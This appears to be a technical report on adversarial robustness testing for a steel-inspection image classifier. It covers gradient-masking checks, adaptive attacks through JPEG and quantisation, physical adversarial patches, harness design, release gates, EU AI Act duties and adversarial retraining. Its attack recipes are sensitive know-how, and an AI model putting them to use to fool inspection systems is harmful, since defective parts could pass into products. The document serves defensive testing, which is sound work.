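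*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five warning signs. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports all five checks for one defended model:

| Check | Sign of masking | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one step with many | One step does more damage | Accuracy 76.81% after 1 step, 44.83% after 40 |
| Compare a direct attack with one from another model | The transferred attack does more damage | 44.83% direct, 70.13% transferred |
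| Remove the budget | Some images survive | Accuracy 0% |
| Try 100,000 random changes per image | They find errors that PGD missed | None found |
| Raise the budget | Accuracy hardly falls | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at 8, 16, 32 and 64 grey steps |

The model shows none of the five signs. However, *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that a truly robust model should not lose much accuracy under a stronger attack. By that standard, the fall from 77% to 45% in the first row looks suspicious, unless the single step used only a small part of the budget, so a tester needs to know the step size to interpret such a comparison.

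In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned checks like these into six automatic tests. When they removed the perturbation budget for six published robust models, the attack still failed on at least two of the ten images tested per model. They concluded that the models' published robustness figures were unreliable. They also warned that a stronger attack may succeed even when none of the six tests detects a problem.

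### Why attacks have to be adaptive

An adaptive attack can be far stronger than a standard one. Pintor and colleagues tested a system that compresses each image as JPEG and also distorts its own class scores. They repeated the original test by creating attack images against the network without the compression, then running those images on the full system, which remained 74% accurate. An attack that accounted for both the compression and the score distortion reduced accuracy to about 1%.

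To attack through compression, the tester compresses the current image, computes the gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the uncompressed image as if compression had changed nothing. Compression changes the image only slightly, so the gradient is accurate enough to be useful over many steps. The same method works for rounding. If the preprocessing is random, the tester averages the gradients over many random draws, as Khan and Krawczyk did with shifted images.

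*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented 13 defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That conclusion may be out of date. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which one AI agent broke 75% of simplified, puzzle-like defences but only 13% of those in real code, while another model broke 54% and 21%. Coding agents have improved since then. A plant could let an agent write the adaptive attack, because an engineer can easily check the results by confirming that each altered image is within the budget and that the unmodified inspection system accepts it.

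### Pinning and validating the attack code

Even a strong attack can fail if it is poorly implemented. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular Python libraries returned the last image of the search, even when that image did not fool the model and an earlier one had.

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. (They count 815 experiments, although their breakdown adds up to 650.) For each image, they took the smallest successful change that any attack had found, then scored every implementation against this combined result. The score, called optimality, compares how much each lowers the model's accuracy, averaged over a range of limits on the size of the change. If a model starts at 100% accuracy and averages 40% under the combined result but 50% under the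 implementation being scored, the optimality is (100 − 50)/(100 − 40), or 83%.

Few implementations came close to 100%. For ℓ∞ attacks on small photographs, the two best were versions of APGD, which scored 97.6% and 97.5%, while the one-step method scored 62.9%. Scores also depended on the library. With the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code but only 26% in a library called ART. By default, ART restarted the search five times instead of once, so it used up the permitted passes too early.

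The original code was not always better. For ℓ∞ attacks on larger photographs, it scored 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97.0% using a different loss. A few implementations crashed under certain conditions.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 update, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues identify four attacks, including APGD, that consistently did best, and advise practitioners to audit attack code before relying on it. The benchmark covers only gradient-based attacks on everyday photographs, so its ranking may not hold for images of steel.

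A plant should treat the attack code as part of the fixture. It should record the library and its exact version, the loss, the step size, the number of steps and restarts, and the random seed, and it should turn off automatic updates. Before relying on the code, it should test it on a public model with a known result. In Croce and Hein's tests, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one of Mądry and colleagues' networks to 44.04%, so an installation that gives 55% for the same network, images and budget has a fault.

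Pinned attack code eventually becomes outdated, and a score change caused by replacing it can be mistaken for a change in the model. Suppose version 1 of the model scored 70% with the old code and version 2 scores 64% with the new code. The plant should also run the new code on version 1. If version 1 now scores 63%, the attack has improved and the model has not become weaker. The plant can make this comparison only if it keeps its old models.

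### From the file to the camera

A change computed in a file has to survive printing, lighting and the lens before it can affect a real inspection. The usual way to design a mark that does so is expectation over transformation. Instead of maximising the loss for one image, the attack maximises the average loss over a range of conditions:

max over δ of the average, for t drawn from T, of L(y, f(A(x, δ, t)))

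Here δ is the pattern of the mark and T is the range of conditions, such as angles, brightness levels and amounts of blur. A(x, δ, t) is the image of part x with the mark on it under condition t. At each step the attack draws several conditions at random, averages their gradients and adjusts the mark. The method would normally favour a mark that works 60% of the time under all five lamp settings over one that always works under one setting but never under the other four, which has an average success rate of 20%. For printed marks, attackers often add a penalty for colours a printer cannot reproduce, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025).

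Two studies measured how well attacks that work in image files also work in front of a camera. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, computed patches to hide five objects, including a cup and a stop sign, from two object detectors. Without a patch, the detectors' average confidence was 0.97. Patches inserted into the image files reduced it to 0.66, but the same patches printed as stickers reduced it only to 0.90, even though the printer cost about $35,000. Printing and photographing the patches removed more than three quarters of their effect.

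Individual objects differed widely from the average. One printed patch lowered a detector's confidence in the cup from 0.97 to 0.58, while another slightly raised its confidence in a potted plant. Biton and colleagues blame inaccurate printed colours and changes between one photograph and the next. In pairs of photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, the pixel that changed most differed by an average of 75 grey levels. They used consumer cameras, and an industrial camera with fixed exposure and shielded lamps should vary less. A factory can check how much its own camera varies by photographing the same part 20 times.

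Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, printed patches on ordinary paper and varied the conditions in one indoor scene. A 7 cm patch over a cup or a bottle removed the object from the detector's output. Other patches depended on the angle. One on a tennis racket reduced the detector's confidence from 0.92 to 0.13, but tilting the patch by 30° in one direction raised the confidence to 0.77. Another patch stopped working when the image was overexposed, an effect that their digital simulation did not reproduce.

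They also compared a real coloured lamp with their best digital imitation of it. With a patch in the scene, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 under the lamp and 0.14 in the imitation, so the digital test made the attack look much stronger than it was. Their abstract reports this as a 64% discrepancy. *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, a blog post from the industrial cybersecurity alliance ISAGCA, says field tests showed losses of up to 64%, but the figure seems to come from this indoor experiment, which did not involve a factory.

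A useful suggestion in the post is to send parts with printed adversarial patterns through a new line during factory acceptance testing, when the buyer checks the equipment. ISAGCA recommends varying the lighting, camera angle, conveyor speed and part orientation.

### Building a physical fixture

The steel plant is mainly concerned about a mill that brushes patchy steel, so its test pieces should be real sheets with real brush marks. Each sheet needs a photograph from before the brushing to show that the system rejected it in that state. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the marks caused the system to accept it.

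Line speed blurs the image. If the sheet moves at 2 metres per second and the exposure lasts half a millisecond, the steel travels 1 mm during the exposure. With pixels 0.5 mm wide, a one-pixel brush mark lying across the direction of travel spreads over about two pixels, and its contrast falls from 80 grey steps to about 40. A test on a stationary sheet would therefore overstate the mark's effect.

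Testing every combination of three levels each of light, angle, focus and speed requires 81 settings, which takes 13.5 hours with ten pieces at one minute per pass. A standard nine-setting design takes 1.5 hours and still pairs every level of each factor with every level of the others, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when three or four factors are at particular levels.

The 90 passes involve only ten pieces, so they are not 90 independent tests. If none of the ten is ever accepted, up to 26% of similar pieces could still be accepted under at least one of the nine settings, at 95% confidence. To show a low failure rate, the plant needs to test more pieces rather than run more passes with the same ten.

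Some physical fixtures need no marked parts. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack that uses a small scratch on a camera's lens or protective cover, which can pass for ordinary wear. A plant could scratch a spare cover and fit it for an hour. *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova and Shumitskaya, 2026) describes fooling a face-recognition camera with a pattern on a phone screen, which testers can change without printing anything. Biton and colleagues used a projector and a camera to optimise a pattern on the real object, which avoids the weakening that occurs when an attack moves from file to camera. The projector worked better on light surfaces, so dark or shiny steel may be harder to test this way.

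### Choosing a form for each fixture

Whether to store attack images or recompute them depends mainly on whether the attack uses the model under test. If it doesn't, the plant can store the images without weakening the test. For example, an intruder with only a public copy of the steel classifier would produce the same images whichever version the plant was running. The 100 random arrangements of drawn scratches don't depend on the model either, provided that the plant stores all 9,000 images, not only those that fooled version 1. If the attack uses the model's gradients or scores, the plant has to recompute it for each version. If the attacker would touch the part, lamps or lens, the plant also needs a physical fixture.

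| Form | Cost per run | Repeatability | Steel fixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Seconds to minutes of computing | Exact, if the software is unchanged | Attack from a copy; drawn scratches and stains; past failures of any kind |
| Recomputed | Minutes to hours of computing | Close, with small differences between random starts | Full-knowledge attack; forced rejects |
| Physical | Hours of staff and line time | Approximate, because marks wear and lamps age | Brushed and oiled sheets; changed lighting |

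The plant can run the stored fixtures after every change to the model or software, and the recomputed ones on every version it might release. It should repeat the physical tests when it changes the camera, lamps, lens or line speed, or when a digital test reveals a new weakness that a supplier could exploit. For a new model on unchanged equipment, it can often replay photographs of the marked sheets instead, as long as the model isn't used to take them.

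When two forms of a test give different results, the threat model determines which result matters. If the full-knowledge attack succeeds on the image file but nobody can reproduce it on steel, the plant can worry less about tampering at the mill. An intruder on the camera link could still use the attack, because it doesn't require touching the steel.

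## Running the tests beside a production model

Once a plant has chosen its fixtures, it has to decide when to run them, which copy of the model to test, and how to respond to the results. Little evidence has been published on these decisions. It consists mainly of proposed frameworks, a case study with synthetic data, and industrial trials whose results are confidential. A plant therefore has to design its test harness mostly by reasoning and arithmetic.

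### The case for repeating tests

A robustness score applies to one model, with one kind of preprocessing on one device, tested on certain images against the attacks the testers knew about. Any of these can change after release, which can make the old score wrong.

Plants retrain their models, and a new version can have different weaknesses even if the training method is the same. Resizing undid most of the damage from one attack that Winter and colleagues tested, so a software update that changes how images are resized during preprocessing could also weaken or strengthen an attack.

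The hardware build is the version of the model that runs on the factory's device. Engineers often quantise the network for this build, rounding its weights, usually to 8-bit integers, so that it runs faster. Suppose the original network gives an attacked image of patchy steel a confidence of 0.89 in "scratches", and the quantised one gives it 0.91. The original sends the image to a person, while the quantised version accepts the steel.

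The images change as lamps age and suppliers switch materials. Bayram and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, expect the data to change during the life of most systems. Ahmed (2026), in *CTML*, a framework for continuous testing, simulated such a change with synthetic sensor readings for industrial equipment. A 10°C rise in average temperature and a systematic error in one sensor together cut the accuracy of an unchanged failure-prediction model from 92% to 74%. The experiment measured ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy could fall in the same way, because a defect that stands out less under an old lamp is easier to hide.

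New attacks don't alter the model's robustness, but they can show that earlier tests overestimated it, as AutoAttack did for many published defences.

Plants need tests between releases because images and known attacks change in that time, and because some software changes, such as automatic library updates, aren't treated as releases. Release tests do cover changes to the model, the preprocessing and the device if every such change counts as a release, and repeating the same stored test on an unchanged build adds no information. A plant needs few extra tests if it releases a new model every two weeks with fresh test images each time, but many more if it runs the same model for three years.

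### Copying the deployed system

The harness should test a copy of the exact build on the line, including the quantised weights, the preprocessing and the decision rule. Small differences in how software handles images can change the result:

- **Resizing.** Suppose the software shrinks an image from 2,240 × 2,240 pixels to 224 × 224 by keeping one pixel from each block of 100. An intruder who alters only those pixels, 1% of the total, controls everything the network receives. If the harness averages each block instead, the same attack has a hundredth of the effect and the test misses the weakness.
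- **Colour order.** Some libraries store colours as red, green, blue and others as blue, green, red. A mix-up swaps red and blue.
- **Transparency.** Some image files have a fourth channel, called alpha, that records how opaque each pixel is. For a half-transparent pixel of brightness 200, software that blends the image with a black background gives 100, while software that ignores alpha gives 200. A person and the model could therefore see different images in the same file. Inspection cameras don't normally record transparency, so the harness and the line can both refuse files that contain it.

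To check that the copy matches the production model, engineers can run a few hundred ordinary images from the line through it and compare its classes and confidences with those recorded on the line. They should also compare the hashes of the two model files.

Quantisation complicates recomputed attacks because rounding can leave the attack without usable gradients. The harness can compute the attack on the original network, then run every altered image through the quantised build and count only the quantised build's results. An attack that needs no gradients, such as Square Attack, can be used to check this method.

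These tests are best kept off the live system. The 9,000 passes of the added-scratches fixture would take 45 seconds at 5 milliseconds each, and a line that inspects ten parts a second would produce 450 parts in that time. A test result could also trigger the reject arm, or an attacked image could end up in the archive engineers use for retraining. Physical fixtures, however, have to go through the real station. The plant can run them during a planned stop, with permanent marks on the test pieces so that nobody ships them.

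### Fixtures, results and access

CTML divides a harness into four parts. A test registry holds versioned test definitions, and a test runner carries them out. A result store keeps past results, and an integration layer connects the other parts to the company's software-release and monitoring tools. For an inspection model, the registry would hold the fixtures. Engineers who correct a label or change an attack setting should always save a new version of the fixture rather than overwrite it, so that each old result still refers to the test that produced it.

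The result log should record the build fingerprint, the fixture version, the random seed, and the outcome and confidence for every image. It also has to distinguish attacks the model resisted from attacks that crashed, because counting crashes as resistance would overstate robustness. CTML sensibly gives the whole run the status "error" if any test breaks.

*Automating Adversarial Robustness Testing of DNN Models* (Negura and Grobler, 2022) lists what a platform needs to run adversarial tests automatically, including adjustable attacks, custom steps that match the test images to the model's inputs, and a pass criterion based on a single robustness measure. Negura and Grobler work for NavInfo Europe, which has such a platform. A single measure works well within one fixture, but if it covers all fixtures, it could hide complete failure on a rare defect.

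Access to the fixtures should be limited, because a stored image that fools the current model is a working attack. A mill that learned which brush marks pass inspection would no longer need to find them by experiment. Suppliers should see neither the fixtures nor the detailed results, and the harness should log every employee who opens them. The engineers who train the model need to know what kinds of failure occurred, but they should not have the images that decide whether the next version passes. Changing a pass criterion should require approval from someone who is not responsible for the release date.

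### When to run the tests

Each trigger calls for different tests.

| Trigger | What may have changed | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New model, software or device build | Model, preprocessing or rounding | Stored and recomputed fixtures, before release |
| Drift alarm | Images | Fixtures with recent, newly labelled base images |
| New attack with public code | Knowledge of the model's weaknesses | The new attack on the current and previous versions |
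| Fixed date, such as the first of the month | Anything nobody recorded | Stored fixtures on a fresh copy of the live build |
| New lamp, lens or line speed | Images | Physical fixtures, and new base images |

Rerunning the old base images after a drift alarm would miss the change that triggered it, but new images take time to collect. If 1% of parts are defective, the plant has to inspect about 9,000 parts to find 90 defective ones, and someone has to label them. Negura and Grobler also identify the cost of labelled data as an obstacle to measuring robustness.

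Most recent additions to MITRE's ATLAS concern chatbots and software agents, so a plant that ran its tests after every ATLAS update would waste much of the effort. New public code for attacking image models is a better reason to test, especially if it outperforms the attacks the plant already uses.

### What a run costs

For an attack that uses gradients, the computing time is roughly

time = images × steps × random starts × time per step

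Each step classifies the image and computes the gradient, which takes roughly twice as long as classifying, so a step takes about as long as three ordinary passes through the model. The six steel fixtures therefore need the following amounts of computing.

| Fixture | Calculation | Equivalent passes |
|---|---|---|
| Added scratches | 90 images × 100 arrangements | 9,000 |
| Covered defect | 90 images × 100 positions | 9,000 |
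| Changed lighting | 90 images × 61 brightness levels | 5,490 |
| Attack from a copy | 90 stored images | 90 |
| Full-knowledge attack | 90 images × 20 steps × 5 starts × 3 | 27,000 |
| Forced rejects | 45 images × 20 steps × 5 starts × 3 | 13,500 |
| Total | | 64,080 |

At 5 milliseconds per pass, the whole set takes a little over five minutes. A much more thorough test, with 2,000 images, 100 steps and ten starts, would take 8.3 hours. If a graphics card costs €3 an hour, the longer test would cost about €25.

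The compute budget should limit the number of attack steps, not the running time. With a time limit, a busy computer would complete fewer steps, which would weaken the attack and make the model look more robust than it did the week before.

Staff time usually costs more than computing. An engineer paid for four hours at €80 an hour to investigate an alarm costs €320, more than the cost of twelve of the 8.3-hour runs. Ahmed acknowledges that CTML does not account for the cost of testing and suggests that companies with few resources may have to run some tests less often.

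### False alarms

Suppose a plant measures robust accuracy for five defect classes under four attacks, using fresh images every week. It raises an alarm whenever one of the 20 scores is significantly below its normal level, at the 5% significance level. Each check then has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

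1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the plant ran the tests weekly, it would have a false alarm in about 33 weeks of the year, and its engineers would soon stop paying attention to the alarms. CTML marks a whole set of tests as failed if any one fails, so it would have the same problem with checks like these.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of checks. Testing each score at 0.05/20 = 0.25% keeps the chance of any false alarm in a run at or below 5%, even if the checks are not independent because they share images. However, the plant will miss more real problems. A check that would detect a certain fall in robustness 80% of the time at the 5% level would detect it only about 37% of the time at 0.25%.

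Confirming failures before raising an alarm is often better. The plant tests every score at the 5% level, repeats any failed check on new images, and raises an alarm only if the second check also fails. The chance of a false alarm is again 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% per score, but the chance of detecting the real fall is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. On average, only one score per run needs repeating. If the fall persists, the chance of missing it three weeks in a row is 0.36³, or about 5%.

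The second check needs different images, because reusing the same ones would repeat any bad luck in the first selection. For rare defects, the plant may have to wait weeks for enough new examples, and the Bonferroni correction may then be the only practical choice.

Engineers can act on some results without a significance test. If a stored image gives a new result on a supposedly unchanged build, they should find out what has changed. They should check the recorded confidence first, because tiny differences in calculation can move an image's confidence from 0.8999 to 0.9001, across the acceptance limit. A newly found brush mark that gets defective steel accepted is also a real weakness, whatever the average score, and the plant should act on it without waiting for the next run.

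### The release gate

A release gate blocks a new model version whose test results don't meet the stated criteria. For the steel plant, the gate could require the new version to pass all six fixtures, handle every stored past failure correctly and match the old version's accuracy on unaltered images.

The steel fixtures allow one accepted image in 90. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of all patchy or scaly sheets, a rate the plant considers tolerable. With 90 randomly chosen images, the new version would still fail the fixture 23% of the time. If it fails narrowly, the plant can test more images, using a limit it set in advance for the larger sample.

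Retraining the model and testing it again is riskier. A model with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 6% chance of passing. If engineers train five such models, test each on a fresh sample and release any that passes, they have about a 25% chance of releasing at least one. The log should therefore include every attempt.

A strict gate can also keep a worse model in service. If the live version accepts six of the 90 attacked images and the new one accepts three, both exceed the limit, but blocking the new version leaves the plant with the weaker one. A manager could approve a temporary exception, with a written reason and an expiry date.

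If a newly published attack succeeds against the live model, it is too late to block the release. CTML can return to an earlier version automatically, but that helps only if the earlier version resists the attack. Attacks often transfer between similar models, so the plant should test the earlier version before switching. In the meantime, it could send more parts to human inspectors or, for an attack on the camera link, secure the network.

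### Frameworks, trials and tools

Confiance.ai, a research programme with French government funding, worked with industrial partners to develop a process for testing robustness. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes the process as starting with a requirement that limits how much the model's behaviour may change at a given strength of perturbation. Engineers choose a suitable tool, apply the perturbation to the test images and compare the results with those on unaltered images. The model meets the requirement if the difference is within the limit. If the difference is slightly too large, the engineers can weaken the perturbation until the model passes. If it is far too large, they stop and report the failure.

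Suppose the limit is a 10-point loss of accuracy, and the model loses 9 points at 6 grey steps and 14 points at 8. If the threat model specifies 8 steps, the model has failed, and a release gate should not let it through because it passed at 6. It is still useful to report that the model tolerates 6 steps.

One of the Confiance.ai programme's tools runs PGD and other attacks through ART, an open-source library. Others simulate camera faults such as vibration blur, dead pixels and missing lines. In the programme's development cycle, engineers evaluate the model before they implement it in software, so the plant would still need to test the finished build.

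Confiance.ai tried the process on welding inspection, visual industrial control and demand forecasting. Awadid and Robert say that feedback from industry led to better tools, but the detailed results are confidential. The trials therefore show that companies have used the process, but not how robust their models were or whether testing prevented any escapes.

The evidence for CTML is public but less closely related to industrial inspection. Ahmed's case study used 10,000 synthetic sensor readings and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The framework's design includes adversarial tests, but the study reports only tests with random noise. Accuracy fell below the 85% limit once the noise's standard deviation reached 0.3. Ahmed also deliberately added the drift and missing values to the data, so the study shows that the software can flag known faults, but finding unknown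 faults in a factory is harder.

A plant that builds its own harness can start with open tools. Besides ART, these include Dioptra, a NIST platform for running and recording tests of AI models, and HEART, an extension of ART for JATIC, a testing programme of the US Department of Defense. Before choosing a tool, the plant should check that its developers still maintain it and that it supports the plant's model format. The plant should also validate the attacks before using them, because ART's default settings weakened one attack in Cinà and colleagues' benchmark.

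### Duties under the EU AI Act

Articles 15 and 72 of the EU's AI Act apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, which probably excludes most inspection models.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the two conditions under which AI in products is classified as high-risk. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an independent body to assess the product, and the classification still applies if the manufacturer can avoid that assessment by following official standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, adds that AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component unless its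 failure would endanger health and safety.

A model that looks for colour faults in carpets is therefore not a safety component. According to the draft guidelines, a camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell is a safety component. A model that checks brake parts for cracks is harder to classify. A missed crack could injure someone, but the model is part of the inspection station, not the car, and the guidelines describe a safety component as part of the regulated product. A plant in this position needs legal advice.

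Inspection stations may count as machinery. Under the 2026 amendment, Articles 15 and 72 no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

*Article 15* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article sets no perturbation budget, minimum robust accuracy or test frequency. It covers faults and errors separately from deliberate attacks, so testing with random noise alone would be weak evidence that a system resists adversarial examples.

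Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that supplies the system, to monitor its performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. The provider needs a written monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*. The log from a harness could form part of the evidence, although the article does not require repeated adversarial tests.

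The high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, and from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of uses, such as biometric identification. Systems in service before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A plant that regularly retrains a high-risk model would need to find out whether a new version counts as such a change.

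## Retraining on the failures that tests find

When a fixture shows that an inspection model accepts brushed or digitally altered steel, the obvious remedy is to train the next version on such images. This usually helps against the attacks used in training, but it can also lower accuracy on ordinary images, create new weaknesses and make the fixture useless as a test. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments with small everyday photographs. One study examined laser welds, and the experiments on poisoned retraining data used readings from a water-treatment testbed.

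### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over f of the sum over all training images i of [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(yᵢ, f(x′)) ]

For each batch of images, the training software runs an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), then adjusts the model to lower its loss on the attacked images, which keep their correct labels. The attack rarely finds the exact maximum of the loss, but Mądry and colleagues showed that coming close is good enough in practice.

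The search makes training slower. With a ten-step attack, each image needs 11 gradient computations instead of one. If the steel plant trains on its 1,259 images for 100 epochs (complete passes through the data) and each gradient computation takes 15 milliseconds, ordinary training takes about half an hour and adversarial training nearly six hours. *TAET* (2025), which studied data with many images of some classes and few of others, measured 85 seconds per epoch with ten attack steps and 270 seconds with 40. A faster method, described in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), takes about as much computation as training with a three-step attack. Adversarial training doesn't slow down the production line, because it adds no computation to predictions (*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, 2025).

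The loss of ordinary accuracy is usually a bigger problem. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published robust models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes, models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same or a similar network. The average loss was 3.5 points for models trained against an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 17.5 points on a harder set with 100 classes. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of images correctly when they were unaltered and 75.3% under attack. These figures don't predict the loss on steel, but a plant should expect some loss and measure it.

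The accuracy lost to adversarial training costs a plant money every day, but the added robustness saves money only when someone attacks. Suppose a line inspects 9,900 sound parts a day, and the training raises the false-reject rate by one percentage point, or 99 parts. It also cuts the share of attacked defective parts that pass inspection from 90% to 30%. If passing a defective part costs 100 times as much as rejecting a sound one, the training saves the equivalent of 60 false rejects per attacked part, so it pays for itself only if attackers alter more than 1.65 defective parts a day on average. Below that rate, the plant might do better to secure the camera link or check the supplier's deliveries by hand.

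### Adversarial images of laser welds

In 2025, García, García and colleagues tried the method on real industrial defects in *Improving Robustness of Defect Detection models using Adversarial-based Data Augmentation*. They had 5,000 images of defective laser welds on common rails, the pipes that feed an engine's fuel injectors. Their attack altered each image until the detector reported no defect, the error that would cause an escape. They trained the detector normally, then continued training it on a mixture of original and attacked images. In a second version, they also added random noise to the attacked images.

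On unaltered test images, the detector's mean average precision was 0.84 after ordinary augmentation (flipping and rotating the training images), 0.82 after adversarial training and 0.86 after adversarial training with noise. At the most severe of five levels of simulated image damage, adding attacked images to ordinary augmentation raised the score from 0.35 to 0.36, and adding noise as well raised it to 0.37.

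These differences are small. The detector with ordinary augmentation scored 0.85 at the mildest level of damage, slightly better than with no damage, so a difference of 0.01 probably means little. García and colleagues also did not train a detector with random noise alone, which might have produced much of the improvement. More importantly, they tested the detectors on damaged images, not attacked ones. The study suggests that adversarial images can be useful as extra training data for welds, but it does not show that the detector became harder to attack. All the welds were defective, so the study also could not measure how often the detectors reject sound ones.

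### Negative flips

A new model can be better on average and still fail on images that the old one handled correctly. Such an image is a negative flip. For *m* test images, the negative flip rate is

NF = (number of images j with old(xⱼ) = yⱼ and new(xⱼ) ≠ yⱼ) / m

where old(x) and new(x) are the classes that the two models predict. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacks. A robustness negative flip is an image on which the old model resisted attack and the new one does not:

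RNF = (number of images j with old(x′ⱼ) = yⱼ and new(x″ⱼ) ≠ yⱼ) / m

Here x′ⱼ comes from an attack on the old model and x″ⱼ from a separate attack on the new one, so measuring these flips requires recomputing the fixture. Replaying the old attacked images on the new model would miss many of the flips.

Positive flips are images that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right, and negative flips are the reverse. The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. An update that fixes 50 images and breaks 40 therefore has the same net gain as one that fixes 10 and breaks none, but the first also introduces 40 new errors that an attacker could exploit.

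Changing the list of classes can cause flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that adding classes narrows the margins between them, so a slight shift in a decision boundary can turn a previously correct prediction into an error. A plant that adds a seventh type of steel defect should therefore retest the other six.

Angioni and colleagues measured robustness flips among seven published CIFAR-10 models built to resist attack. They attacked each model on the same 2,000 test images, with perturbations of up to 8/255 in ℓ∞, and treated every pair of models as a possible update. Even when the new model had the higher robust accuracy, roughly 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips. The models came from different papers and used various networks and training methods, so they may differ more than successive versions at a plant would.

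Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) later found a similar problem when updating a single model. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, they repeatedly updated detectors of malicious phone apps with new data. After updates, the detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware they had previously caught. These ordinary negative flips occurred without any attack on the new detector.

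### Is the new version really better?

In one update that Angioni and colleagues studied, model M5 replaced model M3. The robust error, which is the share of images misclassified under attack, fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net gain of 18 images out of 2,000. The robustness negative flip rate, which is the share of images that M3 classified correctly under attack but M5 did not, was 6.30%, or 126 images. M5 must therefore have resisted attack on 144 images where M3 had failed.

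| | M5 resists | M5 fails |
|---|---|---|
| M3 resists | 1,043 | 126 |
| M3 fails | 144 | 687 |

McNemar's test checks whether such a gain could be chance. It uses only the images on which the two models differ. If the models were equally robust, each should win on about half of them. With *b* images newly resistant and *c* newly breakable, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (144 − 126)² / 270 = 1.2

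If the models were equally robust, χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time but would reach 1.2 about 27% of the time, so the gain is indistinguishable from noise. A manager who saw only the two error rates might approve the update without knowing that it introduced 126 new weaknesses.

Replacing M5 with M7, by contrast, lowered robust error from 40.65% to 36.70%. M7 resisted attacks on 178 images where M5 had been fooled, but was fooled on 99 where M5 had resisted. This gives χ² = 22.5, far too large to be chance. M7 is more robust on average, but an attacker who kept trying those 99 images would find it easier to fool than M5.

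Testing both versions on the same images makes the comparison more precise. For M3 and M5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 percentage points. With a separate set of 2,000 images for each model, it would be about 1.6.

Small fixtures can rarely show an improvement. Suppose the live steel classifier accepts six of the 90 attacked images and the new version accepts three. With so few changes, the plant should calculate the exact probability, as for coin tosses, instead of using χ². Even if the new version fixed three images and broke none, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 25% of the time. That probability would fall below 5% only if the new version fixed all six failures without adding any.

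Some flips come from the attack rather than the model, because PGD starts at random points and may find a weakness in one run but not the next. The plant can estimate how many by attacking the old version twice with different random seeds and counting the images whose result changes. If 20 of 2,000 images change from resistant to breakable between the two runs, roughly 20 of the flips in an update could come from the attack's randomness. Using more random starts would reduce that number.

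Engineers should also look at the images whose predicted class changed. On the steel line, a change from "patches" to "rolled-in scale" doesn't affect the outcome because the system rejects both. Five changes from "patches" to "scratches" with high confidence, all on steel from the same mill, are worth investigating even if McNemar's test shows no overall difference.

### Training a new model to keep old strengths

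Angioni and colleagues also developed a training method to reduce robustness flips. It starts from the new, more robust model and continues adversarial training with three terms in the loss for each attacked image x′:

γ · L(y, f(x′)) + α · D(f(x′), start(x′)) + β · [old model is right on x′] · D(f(x′), old(x′))

Here f, start and old are the models' class scores, not their predicted classes. D is half the squared distance between two sets of scores, and the bracket equals 1 if the old model classifies x′ correctly and 0 if not. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second keeps the model's scores close to those of the starting model, and the third keeps them close to the old model's scores wherever the old model was right.

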